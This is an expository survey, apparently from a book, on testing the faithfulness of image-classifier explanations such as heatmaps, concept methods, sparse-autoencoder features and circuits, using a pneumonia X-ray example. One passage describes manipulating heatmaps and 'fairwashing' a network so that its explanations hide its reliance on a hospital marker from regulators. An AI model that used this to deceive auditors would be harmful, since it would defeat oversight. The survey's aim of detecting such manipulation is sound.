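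For the network that accepts either cue, suppose the patch covers 10% of the X-ray and the marker 2%, and each heatmap colours its region evenly. A heatmap of both cues has inside = 1, outside = 0, show = 1 and hide = 0, so its MSI is 1 − 0.12 = 0.88. A heatmap of the patch alone has outside = 1, because the marker is still visible there, so it gets 0.5 − 0.10 = 0.40. A heatmap of an equally large piece of the shoulder gets −0.60. The metric gives partial credit for finding one sufficient cause and full credit for finding both, which seems right.

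A heatmap of the marker alone would score 0.48, higher than the patch's 0.40, only because the marker is smaller. The penalty for size reflects a preference for compact explanations, and nothing in the network's behaviour justifies it here. The first objection also applies to MSI, because the network still receives images with large parts blacked out.

Singh and colleagues then trained an explanation method on a goal close to the metric, so its good score is unsurprising. Their results for small photographs also show that the older insertion and deletion tests can conflict. The new method beat Grad-CAM on insertion (0.739 against 0.637), but Grad-CAM did better on deletion, where lower scores are better (0.384 against 0.581). Singh and colleagues suggest that these photographs contain several informative regions.

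### How far the metrics agree

If the tests all measured faithfulness, they should rank explanation methods in roughly the same order. Tomsett and colleagues checked this in 2019 with four methods and an edge filter, on 10,000 small photographs and one network. They used statistics from psychological testing, including one that measures how well the rankings from different photographs agree. It is 1 if every photograph produces the same ranking and 0 if the agreement is no better than chance. Researchers often consider anything below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, or 0.37 with the edge filter excluded. A method's average score is therefore little help in predicting whether it will explain the next image well.

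The order of removal mattered even more. SHAP and a gradient method ranked highest when the most important pixels were removed first. When the least important were removed first, the edge filter and a method called deep Taylor decomposition ranked highest, and the gradient method ranked last. Tomsett and colleagues attribute part of this to replacing removed pixels with the average colour. This changes an edge's contrast but leaves the edge visible, and it removes very little from plain areas, which edge-like heatmaps rank as unimportant. They present their study as an illustration of what can go wrong with one network, and don't claim that the numbers hold for others.

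Stassin, Englebert and colleagues later made a broader comparison in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*. They applied 14 metrics to nine explanation methods, using three combinations of network and photo collection with 2,000 images each. They also included three dummy methods that don't explain anything: random noise, an edge filter and a blob in the centre of the image.

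Six of the 14 metrics were supposed to measure faithfulness, but no pair of those six agreed significantly on all three combinations. The best-matched pairs reached correlations of about 0.8 on some combinations but not on others. The colour used to replace removed pixels also had a large effect. For pixel flipping, the correlation between rankings made with two different colours was sometimes below 0.2. For one metric that removes square patches instead of single pixels, the correlation stayed above 0.85 whatever the colour.

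The study's most worrying result is that none of the faithfulness metrics consistently ranked all three dummy methods near the bottom. Pixel flipping and the patch version both ranked random noise highly with one of the networks. Another metric, which checks whether the probability keeps rising as the tester adds more important pixels, ranked the central blob best on one photo collection and worst on another.

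Some disagreement between tests is harmless, and Rong and colleagues point out that perfect agreement might not be desirable, because one method may be good at finding the important pixels and another at finding the unimportant ones. The example with two sufficient cues supports them. But this can't explain why random noise ranks well, since it contains no information about the network. Scattered holes probably damage an image wherever they fall, as the drop to 0.5% in the ROAR study suggests. A developer can reasonably use these tests to reject a heatmap that does no better than a dummy of similar shape when the removed pixels are filled in several different ways. Choosing the best of several methods by a small difference on one metric is much harder to defend.

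### Concepts that change with the example images

Instead of altering the image, a tester can alter the network's internal activations, but must first know what those activations stand for. Concept methods such as TCAV get their labels from a separate collection of images in which people have marked the concepts. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much the choice of collection matters by explaining the same network, which recognises 365 types of scene, with two widely used collections.

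The explanations differed greatly between the two collections. For an ice hockey arena, the top concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with one collection, and plaything and road with the other. Another method labels single neurons by the concept they respond to most. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different labels from the two collections. Neuron 239 was labeled a detector of pool tables using one collection and of horses using the other.

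For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the directions that the two collections gave for the same concept. The average similarity over 32 concepts was 0.078, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The directions still separated images with and without the concept fairly well, with an average AUC above 0.85, so poor learning does not explain the low similarity. Apparently a network's activations allow many ways to tell dogs from other things, and which one the analyst finds depends on the images. A step along one direction may raise the score while a step along another does not.

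Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that concepts are often harder to learn than the class they are meant to explain. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, and all five were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. This makes it doubtful that the network first recognises the parts and then infers the room from them. They recommend using collections that resemble the network's training data, and only concepts that are easy to learn. For the X-ray, an analyst should collect markers from the hospitals that supplied the training images rather than photographs of metal letters in general.

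*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of concepts and finds where each one appears in the image. It measures how much a concept matters to a decision by blanking out the concept's region and dividing the fall in the label's probability by the original probability. This method has both problems with altered images. In the X-ray where either cue is enough, blanking out one cue leaves the probability unchanged, so both concepts would get a weight of zero. The final heatmap, which is the weighted sum of the concepts' maps, would then be blank.

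### Switching off features inside the network

Feature visualisation doesn't need a collection of labelled images. It adjusts an artificial image to activate a chosen neuron, or raise the score for a class, as much as possible. Simonyan and colleagues did this for classes in the same paper that introduced gradient heatmaps. The resulting picture shows something that can activate the neuron, but not whether the neuron was active for a given X-ray or affected its score. Elisha and colleagues note that such pictures are also hard to match with concepts people know.

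Sparse autoencoders, the dictionaries of features described earlier, allow a more direct test. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines a network that recognises aircraft types. The experimenters translate the network's late activations into dictionary features, set one feature to zero, translate the result back and run the rest of the network. They set the feature to zero either only where it is strongest or at all 49 places in the 7 by 7 grid.

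Two controls make the experiment informative. In one, the experimenters switch off a random feature instead. In the other, they translate the activations into features and back without changing any features, because the translation itself loses some information. They then measure how much the correct aircraft's score and probability change, and whether the network changes its answer.

*SALVE* (2025) reports that a similar intervention can be highly selective. Suppressing the dominant feature for a class made two different networks fail on that class while their accuracy on the others held up. The paper also notes that other features may still support the class after the dominant one is suppressed. For example, switching off one feature that responds to an aircraft's wing might change little if other features also respond to the wing. Overdetermination is therefore a problem inside networks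 as well as in images, and a small effect does not show that the network did not use the feature.

The description of a feature needs its own test. Analysts usually describe a feature by the image patches where it is most active. But a vision transformer exchanges information between all parts of the image at every layer, so a feature can be active in one place because of something elsewhere. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) looks for the patches that cause the activity and checks them with an insertion test. Adding those patches restored the feature's activity much better than adding the patches where it was most active. A feature that is active over the lung might therefore be responding to the marker in the corner. An analyst who looked only at where it was active would plausibly but wrongly call it "cloudy lung tissue".

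A correct description of a feature doesn't establish how that feature affects the output. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang and Chatterjee (2026) found that few features in language models have a consistent effect across contexts. Some features with clear descriptions had weak or unexpected effects. Without testing vision networks, we can't assume that they behave better.

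### Circuits, and whether they explain a decision

A circuit is a proposal about which internal parts of a network produce an output and how they are connected. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Žukowska and colleagues (2026) find circuits in vision transformers by comparing two versions of an image. They cut out the object that defines the class and use a program to fill the gap with background. After running both versions through the network, they use activations from the original image along the connections in the proposed circuit, and activations from the altered image everywhere else. If the network still recognises the object, the circuit was enough for recognition. This is better than setting activations to zero because all the activations come from complete images, though the mixture may still be one that no real image would produce.

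*Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) uses a similar test for vision-language models and gives a formula for the result:

Faithfulness = (C − N) / (M − N)

M is the full model's preference for the right answer over another answer, measured as a difference in scores. C is the preference when only the circuit works normally, and N is the preference when no part of the model does. If M is 4, N is −4 and C is 2, faithfulness is (C − N)/(M − N) = 6/8 = 0.75. The published score is an average over many inputs, so a circuit with a high score may still be wrong about a particular image.

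This score measures sufficiency. In the network that accepts either cue, a circuit containing only the path from the marker would score a perfect 1, even though removing that path would leave the label unchanged. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) therefore measures necessity separately. It also tests whether the connections have causal influence and compares its circuits with randomly chosen ones. Circuits of sparse features did better than circuits of neurons on every measure that applied to both.

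A high score can also reflect an easy test. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which studies language models, reports that swapping in activations from another input gave good scores to circuits that the researchers found unsatisfying on inspection. Replacing activations with their averages produced more complete circuits. These circuits were still not fully faithful under causal scrubbing, a stricter test in which the experimenter makes every replacement that should be harmless if the proposed explanation is correct.

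A circuit can settle questions about a decision that no change to the image can, although a list of active components and the resulting score would only redescribe the decision in smaller pieces. Suppose two networks both output "pneumonia" if the lung patch or the marker is present. The first adds the two signals and outputs "pneumonia" if the total is high enough. In the second, the marker signal goes straight to the output and also switches off the lung signal, so the lung counts only when there is no marker. The two networks give the same output for every X-ray, so deletion, insertion and Shapley values must be the same for both, even though the second network's output on the example X-ray came from the marker alone.

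An experimenter can distinguish the two networks by cutting only the link from the marker signal to the output. The first network still answers "pneumonia" because of the patch, but the second doesn't, because the marker signal still suppresses the lung signal. Silencing the marker signal completely would not distinguish them, since that would end the suppression of the lung signal and both networks would answer "pneumonia". This is a good reason to study connections as well as components, as Žukowska and colleagues do.

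An internal account explains a decision to the extent that it correctly predicts the results of such experiments and its labels have passed separate tests. The vision studies of 2025 and 2026 partly meet the first condition, mostly for whole classes of ordinary photographs. To explain the decision on the example X-ray this way, a developer would have to show that the feature labelled "marker" responds to markers, and that cutting its link to the output changes the score for this patient's image.

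## Tests with random networks, altered heatmaps and rival explanations

Suppose a heatmap of the example X-ray highlights the lung. If the same method would also highlight the lung for a network that had learned nothing about pneumonia, the heatmap is no evidence that the network being explained uses the lung, even if it does.

Researchers can check for this problem by applying the explanation method to a null model, a network that lacks the mechanism in question. They can also try to change the heatmap without changing the network's output, or compare the heatmaps of several networks that perform equally well.

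### Heatmaps of networks that have learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced two checks of this kind. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and compared the heatmaps before and after. They began with the layer nearest the output and worked back towards the input until no trained weights remained. They also randomised individual layers and left the others unchanged.

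The second check trains a new network on the same images with their labels shuffled. A large enough network can memorise the wrong labels, and this one reached over 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. If a method gives the same heatmap for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, the heatmap can't show what connects the images to their labels. The paper gives the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses.

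Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both checks because their heatmaps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network, failed. Its heatmaps for a photo-recognition network stayed almost the same no matter how many layers were randomized. With shuffled labels, its heatmaps changed but still highlighted most of a handwritten digit and would have looked plausible. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM heatmap by a guided backpropagation heatmap, also failed.

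The result for integrated gradients depends on whether the heatmap shows the signs of the scores. In one photograph, the outline of a bird was still recognisable after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised many layers. But the signs had changed, so pixels that had counted for the label now often counted against it. The rank correlation between the old and new scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but it stayed high when the researchers ignored the signs. Sundararajan and Taly also pointed out in a reply that integrated gradients passes the test when the scores keep their signs.

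An object's outline can remain in the heatmap of a random network because integrated gradients, with a black baseline, multiplies the gradients by the pixel values. When the gradients are random, the product is a noisy copy of the image, so a user who sees a bird in the heatmap may only be seeing the bird in the original photograph.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and does not use the network. The two looked very similar, especially for guided backpropagation. A very simple network shows why this can happen. It slides a 3 by 3 filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby filter results were positive. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area, so all the pixels there get the same gradient, but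 it changes at an edge, so edges show up even when the filter's weights are random.

The ribs, the lung border and the metal marker all have sharp edges. A method that behaved like an edge detector would outline all of them for any network, and a radiologist might notice only the outline that made medical sense.

### Objections to the randomisation checks

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of task can distort the result. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A random network may respond to the bright strokes, and a trained network should, so a good method could correctly highlight the digit for both. The heatmaps would then be similar because of the images, not because of a fault in the method. Ordinary photographs with one object in the centre may cause the same problem.

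They therefore designed tasks for which the heatmaps of trained and random networks ought to differ. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which images were incomplete. In another, they added shapes to the digits and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. They also placed two photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first of two groups. On all these tasks, guided backpropagation gave clearly different heatmaps for trained and random networks. For the espresso and baboon, the trained network's heatmap concentrated on the espresso, while the random network's covered both pictures.

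This shows that the heatmaps of guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned, so the original verdict was too sweeping. But the method is still uninformative on images where trained and random networks give the same heatmap. If a photograph contains only one object and the heatmap highlights it, a viewer can't tell whether the network learned to recognise it. Yona and Greenfeld conclude only that the modified check gives no reason to prefer plain gradients or guided backpropagation, since both pass, and that it may be too weak to distinguish between methods at all.

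*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that randomisation and occlusion tests can rank explanation methods in opposite orders. On 1,000 photographs, the researchers replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred patches and measured how far the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation did much better than plain gradients and integrated gradients, although it had done worse on the randomisation test. Occlusion tests have their own defects, so this doesn't prove that guided backpropagation is faithful. But the paper also gives two reasons to distrust rankings based on randomisation.

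Noise scores extremely well on tests with random networks. Testers often compare heatmaps using the structural similarity index, which includes their covariance, a measure of how much they vary together. Two heatmaps of independent random noise have a covariance of about zero, which gives nearly the best possible score because the test rewards dissimilar heatmaps. Gradients in deep networks are often noisy, which may partly explain why they pass so easily.

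Second, a correct heatmap should sometimes stay similar when layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to a uniform background, randomising the layers above them can't make the output depend on it. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, the heatmap barely changed, but the network's scores for 1,000 classes also remained strongly correlated with the original scores.

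Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two equally large groups of neurons feed into a random layer, and every activation in the first group is at least five times as strong as any in the second. A theorem in the paper shows that when the first group's contribution is positive, the second group's contribution has at most about a 6% chance of exceeding it. Parts of the image that strongly activate the lower layers will therefore usually remain prominent.

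Binder and colleagues accept the check as a yes-or-no test of whether randomizing the weights changes the explanation at all, but reject it as a way to rank the methods that pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise calls such checks necessary but not sufficient. A method that drew new random numbers for each network would pass perfectly without explaining anything. Passing shows that a heatmap depends on the weights, but not that the network used the highlighted pixels.

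Used this way, the check can still test a specific suspicion. The method in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) produces heatmaps that look like the output of an edge detector. On 100 photographs, its heatmaps for a trained network and a fully randomised one had an average correlation of 0.28, and the selected regions overlapped by only about 4% of their combined area. The method therefore does more than find edges. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised only the last three layers of its network and treated the result as a complementary diagnostic, citing the criticism by Binder and colleagues.

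### Null models and the dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the data with standard software. Some regions of the salmon's brain appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. This happened because the software tested so many small regions that some passed the threshold by chance, and nobody had corrected for the number of tests.

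*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers who study neural networks make similar mistakes. It cites work in which sparse autoencoders found apparently meaningful features in random language models, and work in which circuit searches returned many incompatible explanations of small random networks. It distinguishes four ways an explanation can fail, which the table illustrates with examples from the X-ray.

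| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result varies by chance, or the analyst ran many tests without correcting for it | An analyst checks 1,000 meaningless features for a link with pneumonia, and about 50 pass a 5% threshold |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | A list of separate pixel scores for a network that responds only to combinations |
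| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | The known facts fit both "any bright object in the corner" and "this hospital's marker" |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The analyst measures one thing and reports another | A probe can read the hospital from the activations, and the analyst reports that the network uses the hospital |

More data and proper corrections can reduce estimation error. The paper describes non-identifiability as the deeper problem because more data of the same kind will not remove it.

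To state the problem exactly, the paper treats an explanation as a surrogate model, meaning a simpler model that stands in for the network and predicts the answers to a chosen set of causal questions about it. The researcher has to specify which questions count and how often each occurs, what kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure a wrong answer. An explanation e then has an expected error:

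L(e) = the average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

D measures the difference between the two answers. If even the best allowed explanation has a large L, that kind of explanation is unsuitable. If several explanations share the smallest L, the questions aren't enough to choose between them.

Suppose the example X-ray has a pneumonia score of 0.9, and the score falls to 0.2 both when the marker is removed and when another hospital's marker replaces it. One explanation is that the network responds to any bright object in the corner. This predicts a score of 0.2 after removal and 0.9 after replacement. Another is that the network responds to this hospital's marker in particular, which predicts 0.2 in both cases. If we test only removal, both explanations have zero error. If we test both changes and weight them equally, the first explanation has an average error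 of 0.35 and the second has zero.

Adding questions can therefore rule out explanations. Restricting the allowed explanations, for example to simple ones, can also help, but it doesn't always leave just one. If either of two pathways is enough to produce the same output, two equally simple circuits can fit equally well. The paper recommends reporting all the remaining explanations in such cases.

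Its hypothesis test deals with the more basic danger of finding an explanation where there is nothing to explain. The researcher

1. applies the method to the trained network and gives the explanation a score T, such as the accuracy of a probe;
2. makes B null models, for example by giving copies of the network random weights;
3. applies the same method to each null model and scores the results in the same way;
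4. calculates p = (1 + the number of null models that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1).

If 4 of 99 randomised networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is (1 + 4)/(99 + 1) = 0.05. If the trained network were another random network, a p-value this low would occur at most 5% of the time. This doesn't mean the explanation has a 95% chance of being correct. With only 20 randomised networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a test this small can only just reach the usual 5% threshold.

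The paper tried this on language models, using 100 random networks as null models for each experiment. Probes on every layer of a trained model could tell positive from negative film reviews much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in the random networks. In a test on parts of speech, only the middle layers did. The comparison measures only what training added, so the other layers may still contain the information, much of which is already present in the words and survives a pass through random layers.

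A probe could also easily identify which hospital an X-ray came from using the activations of an untrained network, because scanners leave differences in the pixels. An analyst who compared the probe's accuracy only with chance might wrongly conclude that the network had learned to recognise hospitals.

The choice of null model determines what a low p-value means. Full randomisation removes everything the network has learned. Randomising one block tests what that block contributes, and using a partly trained network shows what later training added. The paper recommends that researchers report which comparison they used.

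The test suits heatmaps less well in the form the paper suggests, where T is the correlation between a heatmap's scores and the effects of changing the features. Consider a network that only multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. A heatmap that scores each pixel by weight times brightness gives exactly the effect of turning that pixel black, whether the weights are trained or random. All 99 random networks would tie with the trained one, and p would be (1 + 99)/(99 + 1) = 1, even though the explanation is perfect. With this score, the test measures whether training made the network easier to explain. A better check of a heatmap would be whether it predicts the trained network's behaviour better than the random networks' heatmaps do.

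### Heatmaps that change while the output does not

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, kept the trained network and altered the image. They took a photograph of a dog, computed the heatmap of a cat photograph, and searched for a tiny change to the dog photograph that would give it the cat's heatmap. The search minimised

‖h(x′) − t‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

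where x is the original image, x′ the altered one, h the heatmap, t the target heatmap and g the network's output. The first term pulls the heatmap towards the target. The second keeps the output the same, and γ sets the balance between them.

They repeated this for 100 images with each of six methods, including gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. The altered photographs looked almost identical to the originals, and their heatmaps closely resembled the targets. The network's label never changed, and its output typically changed by about 0.001. They got similar results with three other network designs. They also made one heatmap display a written message that the explanation had been manipulated.

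Their theory concerns the gradient, which is perpendicular to the surface formed by all images with the same score. Where this surface bends sharply, a small step along it changes the gradient's direction a lot but leaves the score the same. The sharp bends come from the network's ReLU functions, which set negative numbers to zero and so have a kink at zero. Replacing them with the smooth function (1/β) log(1 + e^(βx)) rounds off the kinks, and a smaller β rounds them more. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the gradient's direction can then change by at most βC times the distance moved along the surface, where C depends on the weights.

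For example, let the score be a + 0.001 × sin(1000b), where a is the strength of the cloudy patch and b is the brightness of a corner pixel. At b = 0, the gradient is 1 for both, so they look equally important, but changing b can never move the score by more than 0.002. At b = 0.0016, the corner pixel's gradient is about 0, although the score has risen by only 0.001.

Both gradients in this example correctly measure sensitivity, which differs between the two points. The error comes from reading them as the pixel's overall importance. For plain gradients, the experiment exposes an irregular network and a common misreading of the heatmap. That defence is weaker for guided backpropagation, because its scores don't measure any well-defined response of the network.

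*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats the experiment as evidence of non-identifiability, because two very different heatmaps accompany the same output, so the output can't determine the heatmap. This is right if the heatmap is meant to explain only the output. If it is meant to predict what happens when someone covers the dog's head, the matching outputs don't establish non-identifiability. One would have to cover the same regions in both photographs and compare the effects. If the effects were the same, at least one of the two heatmaps would be wrong about them.

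Later work traced much of the instability to the model. In *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, Tan and Tian (2023) prove that an explanation's robustness depends on the network's, so a robust network gets robust explanations "for free". For other networks, they combine the network with a smoothing function, which makes explanations more stable but, as the title indicates, less faithful. Dombrowski and colleagues computed the heatmap from a copy of the network with rounded kinks, which recovered the original heatmaps. In the formula above, smoothing would remove the ripple and correctly show that the corner pixel hardly matters. But the smoothed heatmap describes a slightly different network and would hide a real sensitivity to tiny changes. In *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, Chen, Guo and colleagues change the training instead, so that the highest-ranked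 features stay the same.

A dishonest developer could also manipulate the network instead of the images. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that retraining can give a network almost any explanation. Realistic images fill only a thin part of the space of all possible pixel grids. Retraining can preserve the network's outputs on realistic images while changing how the output varies in directions that lead away from them, and the gradient includes those directions. A manufacturer could therefore, in principle, remove the hospital marker from the heatmaps of a network that still relied on it. A regulator who examined only heatmaps would miss this reliance, but swapping markers between X-rays should still reveal it, because the swapped images are realistic and retraining would not have changed the network's outputs on them.

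### Different networks, different heatmaps

Rival explanations also arise without any manipulation. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained networks to predict how authentic people find AI-generated images. Twenty-five people had rated the images, and the researchers kept 1,367 after removing images that were unrealistic by design, such as illustrations. They trained each of six network architectures ten times, with different random starting weights and different divisions of the images.

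People's ratings are noisy, so even a perfect model could not match them exactly. The researchers estimated that the highest achievable correlation with the average rating, called the noise ceiling, was 0.82. The two best architectures reached 0.62 and 0.63, or nearly 80% of the ceiling. The other four reached between 0.50 and 0.56.

The heatmaps were mostly stable within an architecture. The average correlation between the Grad-CAM heatmaps of retrained versions was 0.99 for four architectures, 0.85 for EfficientNetB3 and 0.78 for DenseNet161. The most important 5% of pixels agreed less well, overlapping by 41% to 81% of their combined area. Grad-CAM heatmaps from different architectures had low to moderate correlations. A second method, which masks square patches of three sizes and records the fall in the predicted rating, gave correlations near zero on average. The only exception was 0.35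 between VGG16 and VGG19, which are closely related designs.

The stability within an architecture would be more impressive if Re Depaolini and Hasson had retrained whole networks. They had too few images for that, so they kept the feature extractors fixed and retrained only the small network on top that turns the features into a rating. All ten versions therefore had the same feature maps, and Grad-CAM could vary only in how it weighted them. Re Depaolini and Hasson cite earlier work by Watson and colleagues in which networks of identical design, trained from different random starting points, produced different explanations.

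The low agreement between architectures might mean that the explanations are wrong, or that the networks reach similar ratings in different ways. There is good evidence that the VGG networks do reach their ratings differently. People's ratings of authenticity and image quality had a correlation of 0.84, so a network could predict authenticity by tracking quality. Once the researchers removed the part of the ratings that quality could account for, the VGG networks' predictions had almost no remaining correlation with authenticity (0.01 and 0.03), while the other architectures kept a correlation of 0.15 to 0.24. The VGG networks' Grad-CAM heatmaps also differed from the rest, as one would expect if the method is faithful.

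Averaging the predictions of all 60 trained networks raised the correlation with people's ratings to 0.73, well above that of any single architecture. This suggests that the networks use partly different information, although averaging also removes random errors.

Neither finding shows that the heatmaps are correct. To test this, one could mask the regions highlighted for one network and measure the effect on that network and another. If each heatmap predicted its own network's behaviour best, the disagreement would reflect real differences between the networks. If neither predicted its own network better than the other's, the disagreement would reflect errors in the heatmaps. Re Depaolini and Hasson did not run this comparison or apply randomisation checks to their own networks.

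Their main conclusion holds either way. Psychologists sometimes use the heatmap of a successful network as a clue to what people look at. When several networks predict people's ratings about equally well but highlight different places, accurate prediction is no reason to trust one heatmap over another as an account of human judgement.

### Different methods, one network

When two methods disagree about the same model, differences between networks can't be the cause. Re Depaolini and Hasson compared LIME with patch masking on the combined predictions of their 60 networks. The correlation between the two heatmaps was only about 0.5 to 0.6, even though both methods hide parts of the image and record the change in the output.

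Part of the disagreement may be error, because LIME's weights summarise the model imperfectly. Its simple linear formula accounted for about 60% to 70% of the variation in the combined predictions, and often less for the single architectures, where averages ranged from about 43% to 60%.

The methods also measure different effects. Patch masking blacks out one square and leaves the rest of the image intact. LIME hides about 30% of the superpixels at once, fills them with the image's average colour and estimates what each superpixel contributes when others are hidden too. If either of two cues is enough to produce the output, the two methods can disagree even though both measurements are accurate.

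How similar the architectures appeared also depended on the explanation method. Grad-CAM produced moderately similar heatmaps for several of the networks, but the patch-masking heatmaps for the same networks had almost nothing in common. Grad-CAM's heatmaps are coarse and smooth, which tends to raise correlations, while patch masking gives every pixel its own value, which tends to lower them.

Re Depaolini and Hasson decided that LIME agreed too poorly with patch masking to replace it, even though patch masking took several hours per image for the combined model.

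## Tests against a known cause

Comparing two conflicting heatmaps of the same network cannot show which one is right. To judge them, researchers need to know in advance what the network responds to. They can arrange this by preparing the training images themselves, for example by stamping a marker on every X-ray labelled "pneumonia" and on none of the others. If the trained network relies on the marker, a correct explanation should point to it.

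### Two kinds of ground truth

A network may not use a planted cue. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish two things that researchers call ground truth: what determines the label in the data, and what changes the model's output. They judge explanations by the model's behaviour, so they are testing faithfulness.

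In the stamped X-rays, the stamp predicts the label perfectly, but the cloudy patches predict it well too, so a network might learn the patches and ignore the stamp. A tester who assumed the network had learned the stamp would then count a correct heatmap of the lung as an error.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted birds onto pictures of the sky and dogs onto pictures of a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network classified 97% of test pictures correctly when they showed only sky or forest, so it had learned the backgrounds. The researchers therefore took the correct heatmap to be one that marks only the background. But Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a model on the same data and found that it was also highly accurate when shown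 only the animals. Either cue was enough, so a heatmap that also marked the animal was not necessarily wrong.

The scores also depended on how strictly the researchers defined the right answer. The 15 methods had similarity scores between 0.06 and 0.70, where 1 is a perfect match, against a mask that covers the whole background evenly. They scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against a mask weighted by the heatmap of the same background without an animal, and one method's score rose from 0.08 to 0.98. The weighted mask is much easier to match because it mostly tests whether adding an animal changes the heatmap.

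*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) uses images of objects pasted onto scenes, each with one label for the object and another for the scene. The object should matter more to a network trained to name objects than to one trained to name scenes. The test compares the object's attributed importance in the two networks, so it doesn't require knowing exactly how much the object matters. It showed that some methods are prone to marking unimportant features as important.

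### Forcing the network to use the cue

Zhou and colleagues found a way to make sure that a network uses the planted cue:

1. They collected photographs of pairs of bird species that are hard to tell apart.
2. They replaced the labels with random ones, so the birds themselves no longer predicted the label.
3. They altered part of every image with a positive label, by adding a watermark or noise, blurring it, or changing its brightness or hue.
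4. They trained 100 networks and examined those with over 95% accuracy on new images.

A network that ignored the alteration would be right about half the time. With 200 test images, its chance of reaching 95% accuracy is less than 1 in 10^40. In a milder version, each label stays the same with probability r, and the expected accuracy without the cue is at most the larger of r and 1 − r.

Of the 100 networks, 70 passed the threshold. Zhou and colleagues then measured what share of each heatmap's total importance fell inside the altered region, and expected nearly 100%. They tested gradients, a smoothed version of gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. SHAP did best, averaging 69% for regions that covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% that an evenly coloured heatmap would have scored.

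The methods were better at detecting a watermark than its absence. A network can label an image negative because the watermark is missing, and a correct heatmap should then highlight where the watermark would have been. LIME can hide a watermark but never adds one, so if a pneumonia network labelled an X-ray "healthy" because it had no marker, LIME would probably miss the reason. None of the methods reliably found the less visible alterations, which a developer is least likely to notice without help.

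The target of 100% is too strict for some of the alterations. A network may detect that a region is unusually bright by comparing it with its surroundings, which then act as suppressor variables. A heatmap that marks the surroundings would correctly describe that network. The design proves that the network uses the altered region, but not that it uses nothing else. This objection is weaker for a watermark, which a network can recognise without using the surroundings.

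Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an explanation method before using it on the real model. Developers should train a model that has to use a known cue, then check that the method finds that cue. For the pneumonia network, they could run this test with a stamp in the corner, a change in contrast and any other cue they would want to detect.

### Birds with removable parts

A planted cue gives only one right answer per image. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) tests whether a method gets the relative importance of several features right, using 50,500 generated pictures of cartoon-like birds. Each of the 50 species has its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The computer can redraw any bird without one of its parts, and the fall in the network's score for the species then measures that part's importance. The training images include birds with missing parts,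 so the altered test images are familiar to the network, whereas images with grey holes would not be.

One study tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. It measured correctness by comparing each method's ranking of the parts with their actual order of importance. All the methods did poorly on this measure. They were fairly good at finding the important parts, but unreliable at identifying which mattered most.

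On an overall score that also covers completeness and the ability to distinguish between species, integrated gradients had the highest average among the methods that work with any network. BagNet, a network that evaluates small patches of the image separately, scored highest of all. Hesse and colleagues suggest that a heatmap suits such a network because its decision is close to a sum of local contributions. The ranking of the methods depended on the network. RISE, which hides random parts of the image, scored slightly lower than gradients multiplied by pixel values on one network (0.62 against 0.64) and clearly higher on another (0.78 against 0.69).

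The birds also made it possible to check whether the image parts that ProtoPNet matches really look alike. Of 1,000 patches it matched with a prototype, only 510 touched the same body part as the prototype. About a quarter touched no part of the bird that distinguishes the species.

Overdetermination limits this measure too. If the beak and the tail are each enough to identify a species, both count as unimportant. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their test treats the parts as if the network processed each one separately. Their ground truth is therefore correct only as a measure of what happens when a single part disappears.

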